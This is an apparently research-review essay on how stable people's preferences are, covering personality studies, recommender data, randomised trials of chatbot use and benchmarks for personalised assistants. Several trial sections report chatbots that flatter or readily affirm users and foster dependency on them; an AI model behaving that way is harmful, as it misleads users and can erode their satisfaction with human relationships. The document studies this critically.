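Suppose the programmer wants 50-word answers when coding and 250-word answers in Portuguese lessons, while users on average want 120 and 180 words. Her overall average is 150 words, the same as everyone else's, so a profile that stores only this average doesn't distinguish her from other users and misses by 100 words in both settings. A system that sets length based only on the task would give 120 and 180 words and miss by 70 in each. These differences, $-70$ words for code and $+70$ for lessons, are specific to her, and the system can learn them only from her behaviour in each setting.

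Harry and Feng prove that a simulation based on a fixed description of a person can't reproduce such personal responses, however large the language model. The proof assumes that neither the description nor the settings in which the person appears contain any information about those responses beyond her general type. The result depends mainly on these assumptions, which are reasonable for a list of demographics and traits but not, as Harry and Feng acknowledge, for a profile built from someone's choices in several settings. For example, "terse for code, full for lessons" is a fixed description, but it contains the information about personal responses that the proof assumes is absent.

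They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 play the 1,667 Reddit users. When the model was given a fixed biography for each user, 91% of the variation in its behaviour was between users. Naming the community reduced this to 80%, and having the model first choose an identity to suit the setting reduced it to 29%. The figure for the real users, about 1%, is too noisy to be a good target, but 91% is also far above any figure in the studies of daily life. No version clearly matched how particular users responded to particular communities. The average correlations were between 0.004 and 0.026, and the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.04 or more.

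The way a person's behavior changes from one setting to another can itself be stable. In *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior* (1994), Shoda, Mischel and Wright reported that children observed over several weeks at a summer camp tended to repeat their own patterns. For example, one child might be more aggressive than most when an adult gave a warning but not when another child approached, while a second child showed the reverse.

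Recording the task doesn't capture the whole situation, however. Bauditz and colleagues distinguish what people encounter from how they interpret it. They observed 189 people in standardised online group discussions and collected reports from 1,596 people in daily life. Although the discussions were much the same for everyone, people's behaviour varied with how they perceived them. In daily life, some links between perception and behaviour changed in strength or reversed depending on where people were, whom they were with and what they were doing. One programmer may treat a database outage as an emergency and another as routine, but a log that records only "coding" can't show that difference.

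### Film ratings, music and shopping

Personality studies usually last weeks, while commercial records cover years and show people's choices, which are closer to what a personalised system needs to predict. The classic analysis of such records is Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (2009), which used about 100 million dated Netflix film ratings collected over six years.

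Part of Koren's model predicts a rating without considering what kind of film it is. It combines the average rating, the film's popularity and the user's generosity, and lets the last two change:

$$b_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_i + b_{i,\mathrm{bin}(t)} + b_u + \alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t) + b_{u,t}$$

Here $b_{i,\mathrm{bin}(t)}$ adjusts film $i$'s popularity for each period of about ten weeks. The term $\alpha_u\,\mathrm{dev}_u(t)$ is a gradual trend in user $u$'s generosity, and $b_{u,t}$ is an adjustment for that user on day $t$. Koren added these terms one at a time and measured the typical error in stars.

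| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Fixed user and film averages | 0.980 |
| Film popularity can change | 0.977 |
| Each user's generosity can also drift gradually | 0.973 |
| Each user also has an adjustment for each day | 0.961 |

Almost two thirds of the improvement came from the daily adjustment. Koren suggests causes including moods, different members of a household using the same account, and people rating films relative to others they rated that day. In latent state-trait theory, these are mostly states. One day's adjustment can't predict the next, but it keeps one unusual day from distorting the estimate of what the user is generally like. It helps directly only if the user has already rated something else that day. Similarly, an assistant can learn about a user's current state from earlier messages in the same conversation.

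Koren's full model also let users' tastes in films change. In its largest version, modelling time reduced the error from 0.891 to 0.880, or about 1.3%. For comparison, Netflix was offering a million dollars for a 10% improvement on its own system. A small model that included time also had a lower error than a model twenty times its size that did not.

He also tried giving older ratings less weight in a method that compares films, but it was most accurate without the discount. This would be surprising if tastes drifted like the random walk described earlier, in which old choices soon become poor guides to current ones. Film tastes may instead vary around a fairly stable level, although old ratings also help the method learn which films are alike.

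Music listening has a clear daily rhythm. *Global Music Streaming Data Reveal Diurnal and Seasonal Patterns of Affective Preference* (Park and colleagues, 2019) analysed 765 million plays by a million people in 51 countries and found that people chose more relaxing music late at night and more energetic music during the day. A system that treated each evening's shift as a lasting change of taste would make wrong predictions the next morning. A person's evening choices from last month may be better evidence of what they will want tonight than their choices from this afternoon.

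Other changes in taste have a direction. *Where To Next?* (Sanna Passino and colleagues, 2021) estimated how likely people who enjoy one kind of item are to move on to another. Its model predicted later choices of music, restaurants and films better than competing methods. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) studied 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films, and found that predictions improved when the model included each reviewer's experience. Two people who started drinking wine in the same year may be at very different stages, so dates alone are a poor measure of how far their tastes have developed.

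How stable people's grocery purchases appear depends heavily on the dataset. In *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check*, Li and colleagues compared three shopping datasets and found that the share of a typical basket that the customer had bought before ranged from about 19% in one to 60% in another. These figures don't directly measure how much tastes differ between the shops' customers, because a short purchase history or a very detailed product list can make a customer with steady habits appear to buy more new items.

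### When behaviour changes but taste doesn't

In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from below 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Hundreds of thousands of people probably did not suddenly begin to enjoy films more. Koren considered two explanations, that Netflix had become better at matching films to people and that it had changed the wording attached to the stars. A system that inferred preferences from each user's ratings could have mistaken either for a change in what the user liked.

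A change in what is on offer can have the same effect. Suppose a video site shows the programmer 70 dramas and 30 news clips in Portuguese in January, and she finishes half of each. News makes up 30% of what she finishes. In June the site shows her 50 of each, and she again finishes half. News now makes up 50% of what she finishes, although she is no more likely to finish a news clip than before. Someone with only a log of finished clips would see a large shift, and would need a record of the clips she didn't finish to tell that her taste hasn't changed.

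Interaction history also depends on how people find items. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) found that people whose listening became more varied did so by relying less on recommendations and choosing more music themselves. A profile based only on recommended songs would have missed much of that change. People's needs can also change without their tastes changing, as when a new parent starts buying nappies.

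A platform can separate some of these causes by experiment. It could show the programmer January's mix of clips again in June, in random order and with the same layout, and check whether she finishes each kind as often as she did then. If she now finishes more of the news, a changed catalogue or layout can't explain it. Her taste might have changed, or she might need the news for an exam, and the viewing record alone won't show which.

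*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that the share of messages unrelated to work on consumer plans rose from 53% to 73% between June 2024 and June 2025. Most of the increase came from changes within groups of people who had joined at the same time, rather than from new users with different habits. This suggests that many existing users changed what they used ChatGPT for, although a group's share can also shift because only its heaviest users changed their habits or because some members left.

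A profile that listed a user's usual tasks in 2024 could therefore have been badly out of date a year later. Her preferences about the answers may not have changed, though, since someone who moves from work emails to recipes may want the same brevity in both. To find out whether such preferences change, researchers would need the same people to judge answers in several kinds of task, more than once per session and again some months later.

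## Trials in which weeks of AI use changed what people wanted

Randomised trials can separate the effect of a system from everything else that happens to its users over the same months, which commercial records can't do. If people are assigned to chatbots at random, the groups should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbots. In several recent trials that followed people for between five days and four weeks, AI use changed some preferences and left others unchanged.

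### Four weeks with a warmer or cooler chatbot

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They enrolled 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

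Each participant talked to one of five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers made these with a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model's answers warmer when added to its internal calculations and cooler when subtracted. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions, showed personal interest in the user and claimed experiences of its own. The coolest was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations.

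Steering kept the treatment constant. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, steered versions changed by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, while models given only written instructions changed by about 4. But warmer versions also agreed with users more, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the desire to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but someone can keep reaching for a phone that she enjoys less and less. In an interaction history, a rating given after a conversation is mainly evidence of liking, while frequent visits are mainly evidence of wanting. If liking and wanting diverge, a profile built from ratings will differ from one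 built from visits.

The measure of liking was participants' rating of each conversation from 0 to 100. The main measure of wanting was separation distress, or how strongly they agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Average difference | Change over the month |
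|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 points | Difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 | No significant change in the difference |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | Fell in both groups, faster with relationship-seeking versions |

People tiring of the warmer versions explains less than half of the fall in their advantage. Over the month, engagingness ratings fell by about 3 points for the warmer versions (0.17 per session) and rose by nearly 4 points for the cooler ones (0.19 per session).

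Participants still found the warmer versions more engaging at the end. A company that compared the two kinds after one session would have made the same choice as one that waited a month, but it would have overestimated the warmer kind's advantage almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues point out that the preferences used to train AI models usually come from single conversations, when a warm style is most attractive.

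The difference in helpfulness ratings between the versions was steadier. It averaged close to zero (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 2.3) and didn't change significantly over the month. But the ratings themselves fell over the weeks among people who discussed emotional matters with the chatbot.

The evidence on wanting is harder to interpret because separation distress rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The phrase "finished this week" had meant a break until Monday in the first three weeks, but in the fourth it meant the end. Some of the rise could therefore reflect sadness about the ending rather than a stronger desire for the chatbot. The faster rise with relationship-seeking versions is better evidence of an effect because all participants faced the same ending, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

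Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. At the end of the four-week trial, 44% did so, compared with about 28% of people who had only one conversation, a figure calculated from the published odds ratio. However, people weren't randomly assigned to the two studies. Within the four-week trial, goodbye rates didn't differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, because many people also said goodbye to the least warm chatbot.

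Participants who used the relationship-seeking versions ended the month 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjustment for their answers at the start. The difference after a single conversation was 1.3 points, which was not significant. This suggests that repeated use matters, but the four-week group answered just after its last conversation, while the single-conversation group answered after a month without the chatbot, when any effect had had time to fade.

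The researchers then looked at whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23% of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. But liking fell for 41% of people and wanting rose for 68%, so about 28% would show this combination if the two were unrelated. The observed share is lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together. The classification also counts any rise or fall, however small. The relationship-seeking versions did make the combination more common, with about one additional case for every 23 people.

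### When a month of history made no difference

Participants noticed when the chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations. Asked whether it seemed to remember them, they gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100 with the summaries and 33.0 without. The summaries had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, but they did make it seem slightly more like a friend and less like a tool, by about 3 points.

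This directly tests whether answers that use a person's history are better than answers that ignore it, and using the history did not measurably improve these ratings. Because the result is an average, the history might still have helped some people and annoyed others. The result may also depend on the method, since the chatbot received its summaries as written instructions. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which users preferred models fine-tuned on preference data to models given user information this way.

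Akbulut and colleagues ran a trial of personalisation in which 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another to a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third to neither. Repeated use affected people's sense of closeness to the chatbot, and their views of its competence and usefulness, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how participants shared information and sought advice. But all three groups used a chatbot, so changes they had in common could also come from answering the same questions every day.

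In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's intentions to use AI companions changed without any measurable change in their wellbeing. At the end of the month, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations in emotional health and 0.04 in social health, with confidence intervals that exclude differences larger than about 0.1.

### Choosing a human or an AI listener

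In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer to discuss their emotions with a human or an AI. In two experiments, participants described a recent emotional experience and said which kind of listener they would prefer. The researchers then assigned them a listener at random, told them which kind it was, and let them exchange messages for five minutes. The human listeners were other participants, and the AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

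On a seven-point scale, people who chose an AI and got one were 1.2 points more satisfied than people who chose an AI but got a human, and 1.3 points more satisfied than people who chose a human and got one. People who wanted a human but got an AI mostly didn't rate the conversation significantly higher than those who talked to a human. A language model that judged the transcripts rated the AI equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it. Satisfaction therefore depended on more than the quality of the answers, although people who choose an AI may also differ in other ways from those who don't.

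Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The published counts also include each group's original choices.

| Listener | Participants | Chose AI before the conversation | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 529 | 68% | 70% |
| Human | 415 | 62% | 46% |

Shi and colleagues emphasise that interacting with AI makes people more willing to choose it again. Judging by the overall figures, though, most of the difference probably came from people shifting their preference towards humans after talking to one. The comparison is rough because the first question was about the present experience and the second about a future one. Still, a five-minute conversation with either a human or an AI seems able to affect which one people choose next.

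Shi and colleagues also analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants were randomly assigned personal topics, non-personal topics or no set topic. At the start and end, they said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could select both a chatbot and a human.

| Topic | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 | Chose a human, day 28 |
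|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

After adjustment for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high with personal topics as with non-personal ones (95% interval 2.09 to 4.38). At that ratio, a 20% chance of choosing AI would become about 43%. The odds ratio for open-ended conversations was 2.25 (1.55 to 3.25). The fall in choosing a human was statistically significant only for personal topics.

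The non-personal group's preference for AI hardly changed, so a month of daily use isn't enough by itself to shift it. Shi and colleagues conclude that the shift happens only when conversations turn personal. That conclusion is less certain because the open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, although a classifier labelled only 9.6% of its conversations as emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. People's preferences also moved further towards AI when the chatbot validated their feelings more often, but people who already wanted such support may have invited more of it.

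Dropout is a bigger concern, because the analysis includes 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. On day 1, the personal group was 11 points more likely than the non-personal group to choose AI, a gap that would rarely arise by chance between groups of about 330 people. Different kinds of people may have stayed in each group, and adjusting for their initial answers may not fully correct for that.

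### How many individuals changed

Across all 981 people, the share choosing AI rose by 6.5 percentage points, from 25.4% to 31.9%. The published test statistic makes it possible to estimate how many individuals changed their answers. If $u$ is the share who started choosing AI and $d$ is the share who stopped, then

$$u - d = 0.065, \qquad u + d - (u-d)^2 \approx 0.275$$

where 0.275 is the variance of the individual changes, calculated from the average change, the test statistic and the number of people. This gives $u \approx 17\%$ and $d \approx 11\%$. About 28% of people changed their answer, more than four times the net shift, and many of them moved away from AI.

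About 72% of people therefore gave the same answer at the start and end of the month, compared with the 59% expected if the two answers were unrelated. An assistant that recorded on day 1 whether each user wanted to discuss personal issues with AI would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them on day 28. The trial data don't show which of these people changed because of ChatGPT. Some would probably have answered differently anyway, as people did in the retests of AI answers after three days.

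A randomised trial estimates the average effect of an exposure, but very different individual changes can produce the same average. If people's interest in AI companionship rises by 6 points on average, everyone could have risen by 6 points, which is easy to correct for. But if a quarter of users rise by 24 points and the rest don't change, the rank order of users may change a lot, and the system has to identify which users changed.

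### Three weeks with an AI that agrees

In the trials described so far, AI use mainly affected preferences about AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI use also affects how people experience each other. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to no AI or to one of three versions of GPT-4o: sycophantic, meaning that it readily affirmed the user's views, neutral, or challenging. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from topics on which affirmation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

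At the end of the study, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek advice from their chatbot as from close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale (0.19 standard deviations). This effect appeared early and lasted throughout the three weeks.

The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, scoring 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference was 0.20 standard deviations, so a random member of the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random member of the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers had planned this measure as exploratory, so the result needs replication. The comparison is also between two chatbots, so it doesn't establish that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied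 than they would have been without AI.

The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people, how well understood they felt by them, or how intellectually humble they were. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because the AI made people feel almost as well understood as other people did. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this, but they didn't randomise how understood people felt, so something else could have caused both that feeling and the drop in satisfaction.

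In the sycophancy trial, participants in the sycophantic and neutral groups felt increasingly understood by the AI over the three weeks, whereas this feeling declined in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The tasks differed, since half of Kirk and colleagues' participants discussed policy while everyone with a chatbot in the sycophancy trial sought personal advice. Early enthusiasm followed by boredom therefore doesn't describe every use of AI.

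In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Their choice was a real preference about the next conversation, but they made it before they could have noticed any effect on their friendships.

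Comparing a chatbot with an ordinary pastime gave a different result. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and found no overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people per group, a simple comparison of final scores would detect an effect as small as Ibrahim and colleagues' only about a quarter of the time, so the two trials don't contradict each other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the study, the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot, so continued use after a trial needn't mean attachment to an AI.

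### Learning, habituation and changed values

A person can change her answer because she has learned something about a product, because its effect on her has worn off, or because different things now matter to her. A simple model of the choice between an AI and a human listener separates learning from a change in values:

$$\text{preference for AI} = \sum_k w_k\,\big(b_k^{\text{AI}} - b_k^{\text{human}}\big)$$

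Here $b_k$ is how much of quality $k$ she expects from each listener, and $w_k$ is how much that quality matters to her. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the strongest predictor of people's initial choices was the emotional support they expected, followed by the expected absence of judgement. Learning changes the $b$ terms, and a change in values changes the $w$ terms.

Shi and colleagues found clear evidence of learning. After five minutes with an AI, people rated its emotional support about a point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. Those who had wanted a human ended up rating the AI about as highly as people who preferred AI had expected to rate it. People who had wanted a human and got one received less support from that stranger than they had expected. These revised expectations could explain much of the change in later choices even if people's values stayed the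 same. The experiments can't rule out a change in values, though, because people rated only the listener they had met, which isn't enough to re-estimate the $w$ terms.

Ratings can also change as people become familiar with a chatbot, so early ones may be unrepresentative. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants began to see it more as they saw their own companions. The study had no randomised comparison group, but the result suggests that people may bring a fairly stable way of seeing chatbots to a new one, and that this may not be apparent in the first session.

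The falling ratings of the warmer chatbots could reflect habituation, which is a weakening response to something repeated, or participants gradually learning that the warmth was superficial. A month's break would help distinguish the two, because novelty should partly return while knowledge of the chatbot's limits should mostly remain. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had no follow-up after the final session, so it can't provide this comparison.

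A change in values should affect choices beyond the original product, even when a person's expectations stay the same. The lower satisfaction with human contact in the sycophancy trial is the closest evidence of this, because it concerns people's relationships rather than the chatbot. But participants might have been comparing their friends with an unusually agreeable chatbot they had used that week, and the effect could fade once they stopped using it.

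*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people after a conversation with an AI designed to encourage reflection, and found the same increase in intellectual humility after 14 days as immediately afterwards. Intellectual humility is quite different from a desire for AI companionship, so this is weak evidence about how long that desire lasts. Over longer periods, people often stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and 108 of the 439 people who answered the second survey had stopped.

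None of the trials reports whether people approved of how their preferences had changed, which is a separate question from whether a system is rewarded for changing them. The same two survey answers, only humans on day 1 and ChatGPT on day 28, could come from someone who is glad to have found help at three in the morning or from someone who regrets that she no longer calls her sister.

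## Tests of language models on users whose preferences change

An assistant that someone uses for months has to detect when their preferences change. Researchers test this ability with simulated users, because real conversations don't record what the user wanted at each moment. They give each simulated user a preference, have a language model write conversations that reveal it, and change the preference partway through. The model under test reads the history and responds to a new request, often by choosing one of several replies. One of the wrong replies suits the old preference, so a model that recalls what the user said but misses the change may well pick it.

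### One question about a restaurant owner

*HorizonBench* contains 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of about 4,300 messages. The users' preferences change in response to life events. An event such as a new job has a 15% chance of changing them, and when it does, two to five related preferences change together. The event then comes up in a short conversation that doesn't state the new preferences. Later conversations may or may not reveal them.

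One of the users, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in a historic building in Philadelphia. In September, after a break-up, she asks the assistant to listen and not lecture. She likes its poetic images and asks for more stories, showing that she prefers emotional support through stories. Her restaurant has a fire in October, and she wins a national heritage award in November. By this point, the benchmark records that she prefers step-by-step action plans.

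On 4 December, the day before a live radio debate about rezoning her block, the user asks the model to boost her confidence. The model must then choose one of five replies.

| Reply | Style | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A scene in which a lone advocate walks to City Hall at dawn | Story | Old preference |
| Three steps to write on a card and rehearse twice | Action plan | Correct |
| Questions about how a community in Boston succeeded | Reflective questions | Wrong |
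| Quick tips, such as keeping water nearby | Short tips | Wrong |
| An invitation to breathe and notice what she has achieved | Empathy | Wrong |

All five would be reasonable things to say to a nervous person, so only the history can show which is correct. But a real person might want stories after a break-up and a plan before a debate without having changed. The benchmark would record this context-dependent preference as drift. The scoring also counts quick tips and a story as equally wrong for someone who wants an action plan, though that person would probably prefer the tips.

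### How the models failed

The researchers gave 45,006 candidate questions to five language models without the history and kept only those that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer by choosing whatever suits most people, but it also leaves unusually hard ones. A model can therefore score below the 20% expected from guessing, and its score doesn't estimate how often it would fail an ordinary user.

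Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% accuracy. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below 20%. The researchers conclude that models fail to update their beliefs about the user, and they give two main pieces of evidence. Average accuracy was 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on preferences that hadn't. When the old preference was among the options, models picked it in 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies.

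Both effects are small next to the overall failure rate. The models got more than 70% of the questions wrong even when the user's preference had not changed, so missed changes can explain only a small part of their errors. How often the models' wrong answers matched the old preference also depends on which language model wrote the conversations. The share was 38.2% on the questions that o3 generated, but 25.7% on those from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those from Gemini 3 Flash. The two lower shares are about what evenly spread errors would give. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount after a change for all three, at 2.5 to 2.9 points. The evidence that changed preferences are slightly harder to identify is therefore stronger than the evidence that models generally favor old ones.

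A further experiment used 200 questions about changed preferences and included two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model, so the length of the history wasn't the main problem. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference helped considerably, and a paraphrase that didn't name the preference helped almost as much. This suggests that the models often failed to infer the change from the conversations. On the 109 questions where the life event was the only evidence of the change, GPT-6 Astra scored 20.2% without the added sentence, no better than guessing.

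GPT-6 Astra still got half the questions wrong after the user had said what she now wanted. Unclear replies may explain some of these errors, since the two models identified a reply's intended style about 82% of the time when shown one reply at a time. A model may also have picked another reply as better suited to the occasion, and the experiment can't show how often that choice would be right.

### When the situation changes and the person doesn't

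*CUPID* tests models on preferences that depend on context, using 756 histories of eight conversations each. In one example, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, because of an earlier disagreement, and computational methods when writing with Dr Park, who recommended them. Each conversation begins with a request that names the context, but the user reveals the preference only gradually, through comments on the assistant's drafts. The model then has to state which preference applies to a new request.

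A language model scores this guess by splitting it and the true preference into short checklists. Precision is the share of the guess that matches the true preference, and recall is the share of the true preference that the guess covers. The ten models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. When given only the conversations with the relevant preference, it reached 69.6% precision and 84.5% recall.

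Part of the difficulty was therefore working out which past conversations mattered. Among 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst guesses, 86% took a preference from the wrong context. Llama 3.1 405B more often ignored the history and guessed from the new request alone, as it did in half of a sample of 50 errors.

A third of the histories include a preference that reversed over time. Eight of the ten models did better on these than on histories without a conflict, which is surprising because models did worse in the larger benchmark on Mei Ling and other users whose preferences kept changing. The likely reason is that CUPID's users demonstrate their new preference after the change, so the relevant conversations tend to come last. A model that gives more weight to recent conversations will usually be right about these users, but it would be wrong about the programmer whenever she switches between coding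 and Portuguese.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Profiles*, test stable and context-dependent preferences together. Each of the 10,000 simulated people in their dataset, S2Pref, has five stable preferences and five pairs of conflicting ones. Lin Wei, for example, likes natural surroundings in any company, but wants adventurous activities with friends and safer ones with family. In one task, the request makes the context clear, and the model should respect both the stable preference and the one that fits the context. In another, the request is deliberately vague, and the model should ask before recommending anything. A third task measures how many turns of conversation a model needs to infer both preferences in a pair.

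The numbers of stable and context-dependent preferences in S2Pref were a design choice, so the dataset can't show how common each kind is among real people.

A preference can also remain true when acting on it would be a mistake. *PairPref* (2026) tests this by changing the situation while keeping the preference and the request the same. To take an invented example, someone who loves very spicy food might ask for a dinner recipe on an ordinary evening or while recovering from a stomach illness. Her taste is the same both times, but the assistant should follow it only on the ordinary evening. A system that treated her illness as preference drift would delete a correct entry from her profile.

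### Change over weeks and months

*Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao et al., 2025) introduced PersonaMem, an earlier test of whether models follow a user's changing profile. It contains more than 180 simulated histories of up to 60 conversations each. GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.0 were only about 50% accurate, but newer models have since replaced both.

*PersonaMem-v3* comes closer to real behaviour. Its 200 users average more than 4,000 recorded actions each, drawn from 30 days of real social media activity. But to protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with overlapping interests and samples from the pool to create synthetic users, so no user is a single real person.

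Pooling is a serious problem for measuring stability. If one person in the pool watches football every evening and another watches cookery every morning, the synthetic user seems to have tastes that depend on the time of day. If the football fan is active only in the first half of the month, the synthetic user seems to lose interest in football. A model could learn useful patterns from such records, but researchers can't use them to measure how often one person's preferences change. Thirty days is also too short to observe changes that take months.

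*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) presents a benchmark that replays each change in a user from a fixed transcript, so every memory system gets the same words at the same point. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant's replies affect what the user says next, so two assistants may receive different evidence of the same change, which makes their memories hard to compare. Each user goes through five planned changes, three at work and two in private life, with three related sessions before each change and two after it.

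Two of the users go from a low to a high setting for the breadth of solutions they want, and another goes from high to low. An assistant therefore can't do well just by assuming that everyone eventually wants more options.

### What the history can settle

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone for someone whose instructions leave out details. It divides the missing details into those that the agent can infer from past activity and those that it can learn only by asking. A detail is inferable if it follows a dominant pattern or a stable fact about the user. Details specific to the current occasion usually aren't in the history, so the agent has to ask about them. If the programmer tells her phone to order lunch for a meeting, the agent can find her usual restaurant in the history but has to ask how many guests are coming.

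A good agent should infer the restaurant and ask about the guests. Unlike simpler benchmarks, this one therefore penalises a model for guessing when the history contains no answer.

Real details are harder to divide into those a model can infer and those it has to ask about. If the programmer ordered from one restaurant on nine of the last ten occasions, the history is good evidence but not conclusive. Whether to ask depends on how much trouble a wrong guess would cause, and this division doesn't account for that.

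### Personality as a shortcut

An assistant might also fill gaps in what it knows about a user by inferring the user's personality. In *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Big Five personality traits can connect preferences in different areas of life. They had a language model write 1,200 preferences with matching questions. In one, a user asks about tickets for a city music festival. The user only enjoys concerts from a standing area near the stage, a preference that counts as high extraversion. The correct reply recommends a pass for the front pit, and the other three options recommend places away from the crowd.

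In the experiment, the model is given five preferences from different areas of life, but not the one that would answer the question directly. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, depends heavily on which five it is given. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| What the model saw with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No preferences | 25.75% |
| Preferences reflecting a mixture of traits | 29.25% |
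| Preferences sharing the trait behind the correct reply | 63% |
| The same preferences, with the correct trait labels | 76% |
| Preferences found by an ordinary search, without labels | 30.25% |
| Preferences found by a search trained to match traits, without labels | 43% |

In the comparison that produced the rise from 29.25% to 76%, the researchers supplied the user's correct traits, so the rise isn't evidence that a model can infer her personality. They also chose the five preferences knowing which trait the correct reply expressed, so a model given five extraverted preferences before the festival question can pick the most extraverted reply. A real user has some level of every trait, and an assistant wouldn't be told in advance whether a question about tickets depends on her extraversion, her caution or neither.

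The 43% is a fairer estimate of what this small model could do without labels. Gemma correctly identified traits from stated preferences 54.5% of the time. It recognised every high trait but few low ones, so it did little better than always answering "high", which would be right half the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models less likely to describe users in unflattering terms.

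Larger models made better use of well-chosen preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.5% with mixed preferences and 99.25% with preferences that shared the relevant trait, and labels did not raise the score further. On PrefEval, an older set of synthetic questions that other researchers built without centering it on personality, choosing preferences by trait raised accuracy from 67.5% to 82.5%. A model can evidently use a shared trait to apply evidence from one area of life to another, if the preferences follow the trait.

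PACIFIC ties both preferences and correct replies to personality traits by design. Zhao and colleagues required the correct reply to express the same trait as the preference, and they filtered out questions whose wrong replies clearly expressed it too. The five preferences in each profile are a random selection of statements with the same trait label, not the preferences of one person. Real behaviour follows traits much more loosely. Mischel's limit of about 0.3 on the correlation between the two means that a trait explains only about 9% of the variation in what people do in a particular situation.

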